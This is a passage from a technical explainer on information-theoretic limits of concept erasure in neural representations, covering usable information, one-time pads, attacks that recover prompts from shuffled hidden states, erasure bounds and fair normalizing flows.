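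Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest how far real probes are from perfect ones. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's vectors are all distinct, each one identifies its word, so it must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. In English, as expected, the BERT probe left less uncertainty than the fastText probe, 0.23 bits out of 3.61 compared with 0.39. In Turkish, however, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe only 0.23. The estimated information was higher for fastText in six of the eleven languages, though often by very little. With limited training data, the probes had failed to extract information that was there in theory. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information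 is to extract, and that they first need to define ease of extraction rigorously.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They restrict the observer to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes a representation z and returns a probability f[z](a) for every value a of the concept. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average log loss that the allowed predictors can reach or approach:

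H_V(A|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[Z](A)], over all f in V

H_V(A) is the corresponding loss when the predictor receives no representation. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is the variance of the target multiplied by R², the share of that variance that the regression explains. Usable information is never negative, because the definition requires that the observer can always ignore the representation.

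Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can learn as much about the sender's plans from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but someone with only the usual tools for analysing language learns almost nothing until the message is decrypted. An invertible edit can also reduce usable information to nothing.

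Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. For many families of predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, though it is looser for richer families.

### A bijection that defeats linear probes

The swap in the four-point example is a small case of this. Let a be the author's gender and b the text's formality, each 0 or 1. The swap is the map

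(a, b) → (a xor b, b)

where xor gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. Suppose that a and b are independent fair coins. After the map, men's texts are at (0,0) and (1,1) and women's texts are at (1,0) and (0,1), so both groups have the same mean, as noted earlier.

A linear predictor computes a score s = w·z + c from the edited vector z, and gives the author a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of being a woman. Because the score is linear, its average over a group equals the score at the group's mean. The two groups therefore have the same average score, m. The log loss is a convex function of the score, which means that its average is never less than its value at the average score. So

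average loss ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) ≥ 1 bit

Predicting 50:50 for every text already achieves a log loss of 1 bit. For linear predictors, the map has therefore reduced the usable information about gender from 1 bit to 0. The argument applies to any representation in which the two classes have equal means, and LEACE relies on the same fact.

A linear rule can still be right more than half the time. The rule "predict a woman if the two numbers add up to more than ½" is correct at three of the four points and wrong only at (1,1). This accuracy doesn't bring the log loss below that of guessing, because a linear score that rises with the sum is highest at (1,1), where the rule is wrong. With s = 2(z₁ + z₂) − 1, for example, the scores are −1, 1, 1 and 3. Each correct prediction has a log loss of 0.45 bits and the wrong one has a log loss of 4.40 bits, so the average is 1.44 bits,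 which is worse than guessing.

Another observer might apply the same threshold but report how often each gender occurs on either side. The author is always a man below the threshold, while two in three authors above it are women, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty there. Three quarters of the texts are above the threshold, so the average uncertainty is 0.689 bits and this observer gains 0.311 bits. A nonlinear probe that also computes the product z₁z₂ can recover gender exactly, since a = z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂.

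| Observer | Usable information before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor with log loss | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One threshold, then observed frequencies | 1 bit | 0.311 bits |
| Linear predictor that also receives z₁z₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The hiding depends on b being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If only one text in ten were formal, a xor b would equal a in 90% of texts. The two means would then differ, and a threshold rule could be right for 95% of texts. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

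### Observers with limited data or time

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, but a real observer has to find a good one from examples. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) describe an observer who starts with prior beliefs about how Z relates to A and updates them on a dataset d. They define Bayesian mutual information as

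I_θ(Z→A|d) = H_θ(A|d) − H_θ(A|Z,d)

Each term is the average log loss of the observer's predictions on real data, first without Z and then with it.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a mistaken observer may predict worse after seeing the representation. Suppose that A and Z are independent fair coins, but the observer thinks they agree two times in three. The observer's loss in predicting A is 1 bit without Z and ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.085 bits, with Z, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits. If the observer's hypotheses include the true relationship, the value approaches ordinary mutual information as the dataset grows, under certain technical conditions. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for the predictors that the observer considers.

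Pimentel and Cotterell compared fastText vectors with random vectors, one for each word. Both sets of vectors identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with its part of speech, but probes needed many more examples to use the random vectors. In English, the results for random vectors slowly approached those for fastText as the training set grew. A scrambled but invertible representation may therefore be unusable to an observer with a hundred labelled examples but usable to one with a hundred thousand.

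Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's running time instead. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the chosen program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure the observer can learn. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. A conditional version can measure how uncertain a concept remains for an observer who sees the representation but has limited time.

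These quantities can differ greatly from Shannon's. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer, the time-bounded entropy of such a string is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to constant, so the observer in effect sees a million random bits with nothing to learn from them.

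### Permutations that are hard to undo

The xor map hides information only from linear probes, but cryptographers design bijections to hide information from every efficient observer. They call any bijection from the n-bit strings to themselves a permutation, even if it does more than reorder the bits.

A one-way permutation f is quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm can recover a random input x from f(x) with more than negligible probability. Let X be a random string and Y = f(X). Each determines the other, so the Shannon entropies H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are both zero. But Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to efficient algorithms needs more bits to describe Y and then X than to describe X and then Y.

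Transformers trained on rule 30 showed a similar asymmetry. Rule 30 updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s according to the cell's own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe it is hard to reverse, although cryptographers use other functions. The transformers reached the theoretical minimum loss when predicting the row after eight steps, but their loss stayed above the minimum when they had to work out the starting row from the final one.

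A one-way permutation doesn't necessarily hide a particular concept. The map (x, a) → (f(x), a) is as hard to invert as f, but it leaves a unchanged. The definition also assumes that the input is hard to guess. If a model can produce only four representations, an observer can apply f to all four and see which result matches. SIPIT relies on the same kind of comparison, so a public one-way permutation of the hidden states would not stop it.

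A pseudorandom permutation uses a secret key to select one bijection from a large family. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell the selected bijection from one chosen completely at random. Designers of block ciphers, a common type of encryption, aim for this property. Suppose a developer encrypts every vector this way and no vector occurs twice. An efficient observer without the key then can't train any useful probe, even with many labelled examples, because each new encrypted vector looks like a fresh random string. If a vector repeats, its encryption repeats too, so a label for one copy reveals the label of the other.

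With the key fixed, the mutual information is intact, as the theorem requires. Anyone who obtains the key or later breaks the cipher can recover every vector. The results of Finzi and colleagues on pseudorandom generators and one-way permutations depend on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. Encryption can therefore hide a concept from today's observers, but copies of the encrypted vectors may become readable later.

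### The choice of observer

One objection to these measures is that researchers can get the answer they want by choosing the observer. After the xor map, the usable information about gender is 0, 0.311 or 1 bit, depending on the observer. Many researchers study only linearly encoded information, a restriction that Pimentel and Cotterell say "seems arbitrary".

Removing the restriction causes a different problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues study causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network works like a given algorithm. A researcher applies an invertible map φ to a hidden state and assigns some of the resulting numbers to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher replaces those numbers with the corresponding numbers from another input, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. If the network's answers change as the algorithm's would,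 the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

Most researchers use only linear maps for φ. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ can be any bijection, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. The proof assumes that:

- one can list all possible inputs;
- different inputs have different states at every layer;
- every layer has states that lead to each possible output;
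- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a test of whether a network implements an algorithm is trivial when there are no limits on the map between them, because practically every network then implements every algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Using reversible networks as φ, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

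However, the flexible maps matched poorly when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and constructing it may require complete knowledge of the network and its states. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some spurious matches. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

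When the goal is privacy, the choice of observer is less arbitrary because it depends on who might receive the vectors. If a recipient can train a large neural network, a developer should not rely on a test with linear probes. When the goal is to find out whether the model itself uses a concept, the relevant observer is the rest of the model, whose nonlinear later layers may use information that a linear probe misses.

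### Secret edits and the one-time pad

A stronger way to hide a concept is to keep the edit secret. Suppose someone applies the xor map but publishes only the first number, Z = a xor b. The bit b is now a secret key. Because b is a fair coin, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for men and for women, so I(A;Z) = 0. Someone who knows b can recover the full bit by computing a = Z xor b. In the original two-bit map, the second number is this key, published next to the encrypted bit.

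A one-time pad does this to every bit of a message, with a separate random key bit for each. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101. For each of the 16 possible messages, exactly one key would have produced 1101, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext therefore fits every message equally well, and an observer learns nothing about the message from it, even with unlimited computing power.

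The theorem that invertible maps preserve information assumes that the observer knows the map, so this doesn't contradict it. Each key selects an invertible map, but averaged over all keys, the edit behaves like random noise.

A short calculation shows how much randomness the key needs. Let K be the key, chosen independently of the data, and suppose that Z alone reveals nothing about the concept A, but Z and K together determine the original X. Then

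I(A;X) ≤ I(A;Z,K) = I(A;Z) + I(A;K|Z) = I(A;K|Z) ≤ H(K)

The first step uses the data-processing inequality, and I(A;Z) is zero by assumption. The key must therefore have at least as much entropy as the information it has to hide. If A is the whole message, this is what Claude Shannon proved in 1949, that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much entropy as the message.

Hiding only gender can take as little as one bit of key if the representation stores gender in a separate bit. A pad for an entire hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B takes 65,536 random bits, or 8 kilobytes, per token.

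The key must also be new each time. If the same coin toss masks the genders of two authors, the masked bits match exactly when the genders do, so even without a label the observer learns whether the authors have the same gender. With longer messages, xoring two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves the xor of the two messages.

A model can't use a padded vector without the key, because the random bits destroy the numerical relationships that the model's weights depend on. Developers who want a server to compute on vectors it can't read have therefore tried secret edits that preserve more of these relationships.

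### Shuffled and rotated hidden states

People who use a company's language model normally have to reveal their prompts to the company. Cryptographic methods can let several parties run a model together without revealing the prompt to any of them, but Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) write in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that these methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary computation. Some researchers have proposed faster schemes that let a server see the hidden states, but shuffled into a secret order.

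This is possible because a transformer can do much of its computation on shuffled numbers. In a scheme called STIP, the model's developer rearranges the weights to match a secret order of the coordinates. The server computes with these weights, and the user puts the result back in order. PermLLM shuffles the states before certain steps, such as layer normalisation. Centaur combines shuffling with secret sharing, which splits numbers into random-looking parts and gives each party only some of them.

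The security argument for all three schemes is that there are far too many possible orders to try. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be ordered in 4,096! ways, so a random order has about 43,250 bits of entropy. Specifying 50 tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary takes only about 850 bits, so the key is long enough to satisfy Shannon's condition for a short prompt.

Perfect secrecy requires a long key, but a long key isn't enough. Shuffling changes the order of a state's numbers but not their values, so (5, −2, 7) can become (7, 5, −2) but not (7, 5, −3). An observer can therefore still distinguish two states that contain different numbers, whatever the order, and the shuffled state still depends on the prompt. Secret rotations also reveal information, because they preserve every vector's length and, if the same rotation applies to several vectors, the angles between them. A one-time pad, by contrast,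 can turn any message into any ciphertext of the same length.

Thomas and colleagues tested how much text an attacker could recover from these clues. They used 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens and took hidden states from six layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the hardest test, they shuffled the numbers within each state separately and also shuffled the order of the states. They still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the texts perfectly, depending on the model and layer, compared with between 99.7% and 100% without any shuffling. Shuffling each state separately therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew the model.

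The designers of STIP and Centaur also defended their schemes using distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other. On average, the original vectors have no higher a distance correlation with their randomly transformed and shuffled versions than with their projections onto a single random direction. The designers concluded that a shuffled state reveals less than one number would. Thomas and colleagues reply that one number can be enough to identify the input. A random projection very probably gives two different states different values, much as the map a + 2b kept all four points distinct in the earlier example, so a low average correlation doesn't rule out recovery.

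Some newer schemes combine shuffling with other secret transformations. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied KV-Cloak, which protects a model's cache of vectors for earlier tokens. The cache saves the model from recomputing these vectors, and operators often move it between machines. KV-Cloak applies secret rotations to each block of 16 tokens and shuffles the tokens within the block. It picks a new order for every block from about 21 trillion possible orders, but reuses the rotations across many requests.

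Yi and colleagues assumed an attacker who could submit requests and read the protected cache, including blocks from other users' requests under the same secrets. Using their own requests, they worked out the reused secrets. They then tested 3,000 real user prompts on eleven models and recovered every token in every complete block, but not the order of the tokens. For 602 of these prompts, they used a language model to put the tokens back in order, and the results had an average similarity in meaning to the originals of 0.947, where 1 is the maximum. In 100 invented cases, the unordered tokens were enough to pick out the right password, card number or similar sensitive value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

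When Yi and colleagues replaced the reused secrets but kept using their estimates of the old ones, they recovered only 0.412% of tokens. After they worked out the new secrets in the same way, they again recovered 100%. Changing the secrets therefore helps only until an attacker can collect enough data under the new ones. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV, which uses standard encryption on the cache instead of rotations and shuffling. The server still has to decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so VeilKV protects the vectors in storage and in transit but not during computation.

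## What an edit must merge to remove a concept

An edit has to merge representations to remove a concept, but not every merge helps, as the four-point example showed. To remove gender, an edit has to merge men's vectors with women's in the right proportions.

### Matching proportions

Removal means that the concept A and the edited representation Z are independent. In other words, every output z must be equally likely for every value a of the concept:

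P(Z = z | A = a) = P(Z = z)

A deterministic edit always sends the same vector to the same output, so the left-hand side is the total probability, within group a, of the vectors it sends to z. Each output must therefore receive the same share of every group. If the edit sends 10% of the men's texts to z, it must also send 10% of the women's texts there.

The earlier table of 16 texts shows how demanding this is:

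| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 | X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by men | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Texts by women | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Men and women wrote eight texts each, so each output of the edit must contain equal numbers of men's and women's texts. X = 2 already has two of each, so the edit can leave it unchanged. Merging X = 1 with X = 3 gives five men's texts and three women's, and adding X = 4 gives six of each. The edit must therefore merge X = 1, 3 and 4, which leaves two outputs with probabilities ¼ and ¾ that carry 0.81 of the original 2 bits about X. A deterministic edit must therefore discard 1.19 bits to remove the 0.34 bits that the representation held about gender.

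Other features correlated with the concept cause the same difficulty. In the four-point example, setting the first number to 0 removed gender only because men and women wrote formal texts equally often. If half of the men's texts and three quarters of the women's were formal, a formal text would come from a woman 60% of the time, so the formality number would still carry some information about gender after the edit. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the real example of US ZIP codes, which are correlated with ethnicity. Someone can still infer ethnicity from the ZIP codes in a dataset after the ethnicity column is deleted.

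### The most that an eraser can keep

A constant output removes every concept, but it also removes everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much of the original representation an eraser can keep, measured by I(X;Z). As in the earlier proof about many-to-one maps, one can split the information in two ways:

I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X)

I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

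The eraser sees only X, so Z tells nothing more about A to someone who already has X, and I(Z;A|X) is zero. If the eraser removes the concept, I(Z;A) is zero too. What remains is

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A)

An eraser can therefore keep at most H(X|A) bits, the information that distinguishes representations within the same group. The original held H(X) bits, so the loss is at least H(X) − H(X|A), which is I(A;X). If the representation determines the concept, the loss is at least H(A).

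The paper assumes that the eraser sees only X, that there are finitely many representations and outputs, that the concept has finitely many values, that no representation occurs in two groups, and that there are more representations than concept values. The inequality needs only the first assumption, as long as the entropies are finite. The others help determine when an eraser can reach the bound. For example, if all men shared one representation and all women shared another, removing gender would leave no other information to keep.

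The two sides are equal when H(X|Z,A) = 0. In that case, someone who has the edited vector and knows the author's gender can recover the original vector exactly. A deterministic eraser that reaches the bound must therefore be invertible within each group, so it can merge only vectors from different groups.

This condition explains why *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and the label. Once Z is independent of the concept, maximizing the information Z keeps about X is the same as minimizing H(X|Z,A). The paper tests the method on BERT vectors of short biographies, with gender as the concept to remove. A probe trained on the edited vectors predicted gender correctly about 56% of the time, which is close to chance, while another classifier still identified the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same gender accuracy, a leading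 earlier method kept profession accuracy of only 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels during erasure.

### Pairing off two groups

Suppose that men and women each have four possible vectors, and that all eight are equally likely. If X is the vector and A is gender, then H(X) = 3 bits, H(A) = 1 bit and H(X|A) = 2 bits. An eraser can pair each man's vector with a woman's and send both to the same output. Each of the four outputs is then equally likely to come from a man or a woman, so the output contains no information about gender. It carries 2 bits about X, so the eraser has lost 1 of the 3 bits, which is the least it can lose while removing gender completely.

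All 24 ways to choose the pairs keep 2 bits, but they don't all keep the same facts. If an eraser pairs men's formal texts with women's formal texts, the output still shows whether a text is formal. Pairing formal texts with informal ones loses that information.

*MUtE* extends the idea to continuous vectors. Its ideal eraser applies a smooth invertible map to each group so that all the groups end up with the same distribution. Infinitely many sets of maps do this. The practical version favours merging pairs of vectors, one from each group, that differ by roughly the difference between the groups' averages, because language models often represent a concept as a direction.

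Each edited vector then has one original in every group, so running another group's map backwards on it produces a counterpart in that group. This turns the vector of a man's biography into the vector of a corresponding woman's biography. When the researchers turned such vectors back into text, 85% of the words that indicate gender matched the new gender, compared with 46% after adding the difference between the groups' average vectors. But other details also changed. In one biography, a college moved from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. Matching the distributions of two groups doesn't guarantee that each pair agrees on everything except the concept.

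### Randomness when the groups do not match

Now take away one of the women's vectors, so that men have four equally likely vectors and women have three. The two groups are still equally common. The entropy within groups is

H(X|A) = ½ × log₂ 4 + ½ × log₂ 3 = 1.79 bits

and H(X) is one bit more, 2.79. A deterministic output that collects k of the men's vectors and j of the women's must satisfy k/4 = j/3. This is possible only if it collects all seven vectors or none, so a deterministic eraser has to collapse everything to a single point and keeps 0 bits.

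A randomized eraser can do much better because it can divide one vector's probability among several outputs. For example, a line of length 1 can be cut into four equal pieces for the men's vectors, m1 to m4, and separately into three equal pieces for the women's, w1 to w3. Together, the cuts divide the line into six intervals, which serve as the outputs. Given a vector, the eraser picks a random point in that vector's piece and outputs the interval that contains the point.

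| Output | Share of each group | Man's vector | Woman's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/12 | m1 | w1 |
| 2 | 1/12 | m2 | w1 |
| 3 | 2/12 | m2 | w2 |
| 4 | 2/12 | m3 | w2 |
| 5 | 1/12 | m3 | w3 |
| 6 | 3/12 | m4 | w3 |

For example, the eraser sends m2 to output 2 a third of the time and to output 3 otherwise. Every output receives the same share of men as of women, so it carries no information about gender. Each output also has exactly two possible originals, one man and one woman, which are equally likely. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about X, so the eraser keeps 1.79 of 2.79 bits, which is the upper bound.

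*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats the bound as unattainable for groups like these, but its argument assumes a deterministic map, and its own eraser for unequal groups is randomized. One of its options gives both groups the distribution of one of them. With the men's distribution, there would be four outputs, and the best such eraser would keep 1.59 bits. The two extra outputs make up the difference.

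The eraser in the table makes the groups match exactly, whereas Gaussian noise only blurs them. The eraser should discard its random choices, because nobody needs them afterwards and an observer who knew them could often work out the group. For example, if the eraser uses one random number between 0 and 1 to choose the point within a piece, m2 goes to output 2 only when the number is below 1/3, and w1 goes there only when it is at least 3/4.

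### Trading leakage for retained information

A developer may accept a small leak in exchange for a more useful representation. Let ε be the permitted leakage, I(A;Z). The same two equations as before now give

I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|A) + ε

The least possible leakage can therefore stay at zero until the eraser keeps H(X|A) bits of information. Each bit it keeps beyond that adds at least one bit of leakage.

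Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, prove that the bound is exact when the representation determines the concept. Their construction erases the concept completely, then attaches the true label to the output with probability ε/H(A). With two groups of four, attaching the label half the time keeps 2.5 bits about X and leaks 0.5 bits about gender.

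A cruder method is to release the whole vector with some probability and a blank otherwise. It leaks in direct proportion to what it keeps, and so sets an upper limit on the curve:

least leakage ≤ I(X;Z) × I(A;X) / H(X)

Keeping 2.5 bits in this way would leak 0.83 bits.

Zamani and colleagues also compare erasers that see only the representation with erasers that see the concept's label too. If the representation determines the concept, the label doesn't help, because the eraser can work it out. It can help when the groups overlap, as they do in the table of 16 texts:

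| Eraser | Information kept about X, out of 2 bits |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, sees only X | 0.81 |
| Randomized, sees only X | 1.31 |
| Randomized, also sees the label | 1.50 |
| Upper bound, H(X\|A) | 1.66 |

The randomized eraser in the second row merges half of the texts at X = 1 with those at X = 3 and the other half with those at X = 4, so each of the two outputs has three men's and three women's texts. An eraser that uses the label can treat men's and women's texts at X = 3 differently. The man's text and one woman's text share a separate output, so an observer can still tell that X = 3 for them. The eraser merges only the other two women's texts with men's texts from X = 1. It does the same at X = 4.

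### An invertible network for each group

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) build erasers entirely from invertible networks. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible layers, often coupling layers, whose effect on probability densities is easy to compute. The method trains one flow, f₀, for people with a = 0 and another, f₁, for people with a = 1, so that both groups' representations have nearly the same distribution.

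Their introductory example uses points in a plane. The first group forms two round clusters centred on (−3,3) and (3,3), and the second forms two centred on (−3,−3) and (3,−3). The eraser is

z = (−1)ᵃ x

The edit leaves the first group unchanged and reverses both signs for the second. The cluster at (−3,−3) moves to (3,3), and the cluster at (3,−3) moves to (−3,3). The groups now have identical distributions, so nobody can tell from z which group a point came from. The task, predicting whether the two original coordinates had the same sign, is still easy because the answer is almost always yes when the first coordinate of z is positive and no when it is negative.

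Trained flows do not match the groups perfectly, so Balunović and colleagues calculate how much an adversary could still learn. An adversary chooses a set S of outputs and guesses a = 1 whenever z falls in it. If the groups are equally common, the accuracy is

½ P(S | a = 1) + ½ (1 − P(S | a = 0)) = ½ + ½ (P(S | a = 1) − P(S | a = 0))

The statistical distance Δ is the largest difference in probability that any set can give, so no adversary's accuracy can exceed

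(1 + Δ)/2

If Δ = 0.2, for example, the limit is 60%. The best adversary compares the two groups' densities at z and picks the group with the higher density. Computing these densities is usually impractical for an ordinary network, because many inputs may lead to the same z. With a flow, each z comes from a single input in each group, so the change-of-variables formula gives the density.

Most earlier methods trained an eraser against a particular adversary, a network optimized to predict the concept. Balunović and colleagues compared three of these methods with their own on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the concept to remove was sex.

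| Method | Income accuracy | Sex, adversary used in training | Sex, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | None used | 59.6% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared to remove all information about sex when tested against its own adversary, but a simple preprocessing step let another network guess sex correctly 85.2% of the time. Against Fair Normalizing Flows, the attack achieved 59.6%, just below the calculated limit of 61.1% for any adversary, so some information about sex remained.

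How much accuracy is lost on a task depends on how closely the task is related to the concept. On a dataset of US communities, the task was to predict whether a community's violent crime rate was above the median, and the concept was its racial composition. Reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. On medical records, with age as the concept, reducing Δ from 0.99 to 0.31 left one diagnosis as easy to predict as before and lowered accuracy on another from 75.4% to 73.1%.

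### Why two invertible maps can remove information

The success of Fair Normalizing Flows is consistent with the theorem that invertible maps preserve information, because the theorem covers one map for all inputs, and here the concept determines which map to apply. In the example with four clusters, the combined edit sends both (x, 0) and (−x, 1) to x, so it is not invertible. If the eraser released a along with z, the combined map would be invertible again, and an observer could read the concept from a.

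In this example, one can also write an eraser that does not need the label. It reverses both signs whenever the second coordinate is negative:

x → x if x₂ ≥ 0, and −x otherwise

This single function of x folds the plane in half, which makes the two groups' distributions identical, as the reflection did in the earlier two-class example.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*, use the same kind of network but send everyone through the same maps. They train one flow on the whole dataset and another on a single group, then apply the first flow followed by the inverse of the second. The combined map is invertible, so, as they acknowledge, it obscures the difference between groups without removing information. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, the concept was whether a person was black or white. A small neural network's score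 for predicting it fell slightly, from 0.591 to 0.567, where 0.5 is chance.

Many networks designed to produce fair representations also apply one deterministic map to everyone. *10 Years of Fair Representations* applies the theorem to these networks. If every layer is one-to-one, then every layer holds as much information about the sensitive attribute as the input does. Layers with activation functions such as tanh can be one-to-one, unless their weights merge inputs, as a matrix of zeros would. Training can move men's and women's vectors closer together, but the mutual information doesn't change until some of them become identical. This also makes mutual information a poor training target. For discrete data it stays constant over whole regions of weights, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The theorem doesn't rule out removing information with ReLU, rounding or randomness,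 but none of these guarantees that the right vectors will merge.

### What the eraser has to know

Fair Normalizing Flows needs the true label of everyone whose data it processes. This suits cases where a trusted organisation holds the labels, edits the vectors and shares only the edited vectors. A company that wants to erase gender from new texts usually doesn't know the author's gender, so it has to guess.

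*MUtE* fits each group's map with the true labels, then uses a classifier's predicted group to choose the map for each new vector. The whole edit is therefore one function of x. Misclassified vectors go through the wrong map, and the paper shows that these errors prevent the groups from matching exactly.

In the earlier example, the class means are −2 and +2 and the standard deviation is 1. An eraser with the true labels can add 2 to the lower class and subtract 2 from the upper one. Both classes then have the same distribution, and an observer can guess the class with at most 50% accuracy. An eraser without labels can guess the class from the sign, which is right 97.7% of the time. If it uses these guesses to decide whether to add or subtract, an observer can still be right 52.3% of the time. The reflection needs no guesses and gives exactly 50%, but it also merges vectors within a class,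 such as −0.5 and 0.5. Where groups overlap, an eraser without labels may have to choose between leaving some of the concept and losing more of the other information.

The erasure method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses labels only during training. Its encoder learns a single function of x, which produces the erased vector without the decoder, the only part that needs the label as input. The paper's guarantee of complete removal assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept and that training reaches perfect independence and perfect reconstruction. Training on a finite sample does not ensure either.

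Erasing a concept also requires knowing how the vectors are distributed in each group. The limit that Balunović and colleagues calculate holds for estimated distributions, not necessarily the true ones. They prove that if each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation, a measure of the difference between distributions, then the true Δ is at most ε larger than the estimated one. But they note that ε is often impossible to calculate. In their experiments, the adversaries they trained did not meaningfully exceed the estimated limits.

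Those experiments used small tables of data, which the researchers had shrunk to make the distributions easier to estimate. For the crime dataset, they kept 6 of 128 attributes. Estimating a distribution is much harder for a language model's hidden state, which may have thousands of coordinates. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* had to estimate distributions for GPT-4 text embeddings with 3,072 coordinates. Its guarantee of perfect erasure assumes the true distributions are known, so the evidence of removal for these embeddings came from trained probes.

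## Why a non-invertible edit may still remove little

A projection maps many different vectors to the same point, but it may still keep all the representations a model actually produces distinct from one another. An eraser fitted to one concept removes that concept more effectively than an arbitrary projection does, but a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover it.

### Projecting a finite set of states

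Projecting out a direction v merges two states only if their difference is parallel to v. Setting the first number to 0 in the four-point example projected out (1,0), the direction in which a man's and a woman's text of equal formality differ. Suppose a developer projects out (2,1) instead. All that remains of a point (a,b) is its position along the perpendicular direction (−1,2), which is proportional to 2b − a:

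| Original | Gender | 2b − a |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | −1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

The four positions are all different, and the odd ones belong to women's texts, so the full bit about gender remains.

Only the directions (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1) merge any of these points. A larger set of states has more such directions, at most one for each pair. The 100,000 prompts in the collision search described earlier form about 5 billion pairs, but the number of directions is still finite, so a direction drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of matching any of them. The same argument covers all the prompts a model can accept, since their number is also finite. If every prompt has its own state before the projection, almost every projection leaves states that still identify the prompt in exact arithmetic. This holds even if the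 developer projects out many random directions, as long as at least one dimension remains.

Projecting out one random direction does not make the states much more vulnerable to rounding, because it usually brings them only slightly closer together. In d dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/d of the squared distance between two states, so with 4,096 dimensions the projection reduces the squared distance by about 0.02% on average.

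A direction fitted to a concept depends on the data, so projecting it out can merge two states. This happens if a developer has one text from each class and projects out the difference between their states. But with thousands of texts in each class, projecting out the difference between the class averages would merge two particular states only by coincidence, because the difference between those states would have to be parallel to the difference between the averages.

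### Linear erasure

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes a concept one direction at a time. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on the result (Johansson, 2024, *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*). The repetition is needed because a new classifier may still predict the concept from another direction.

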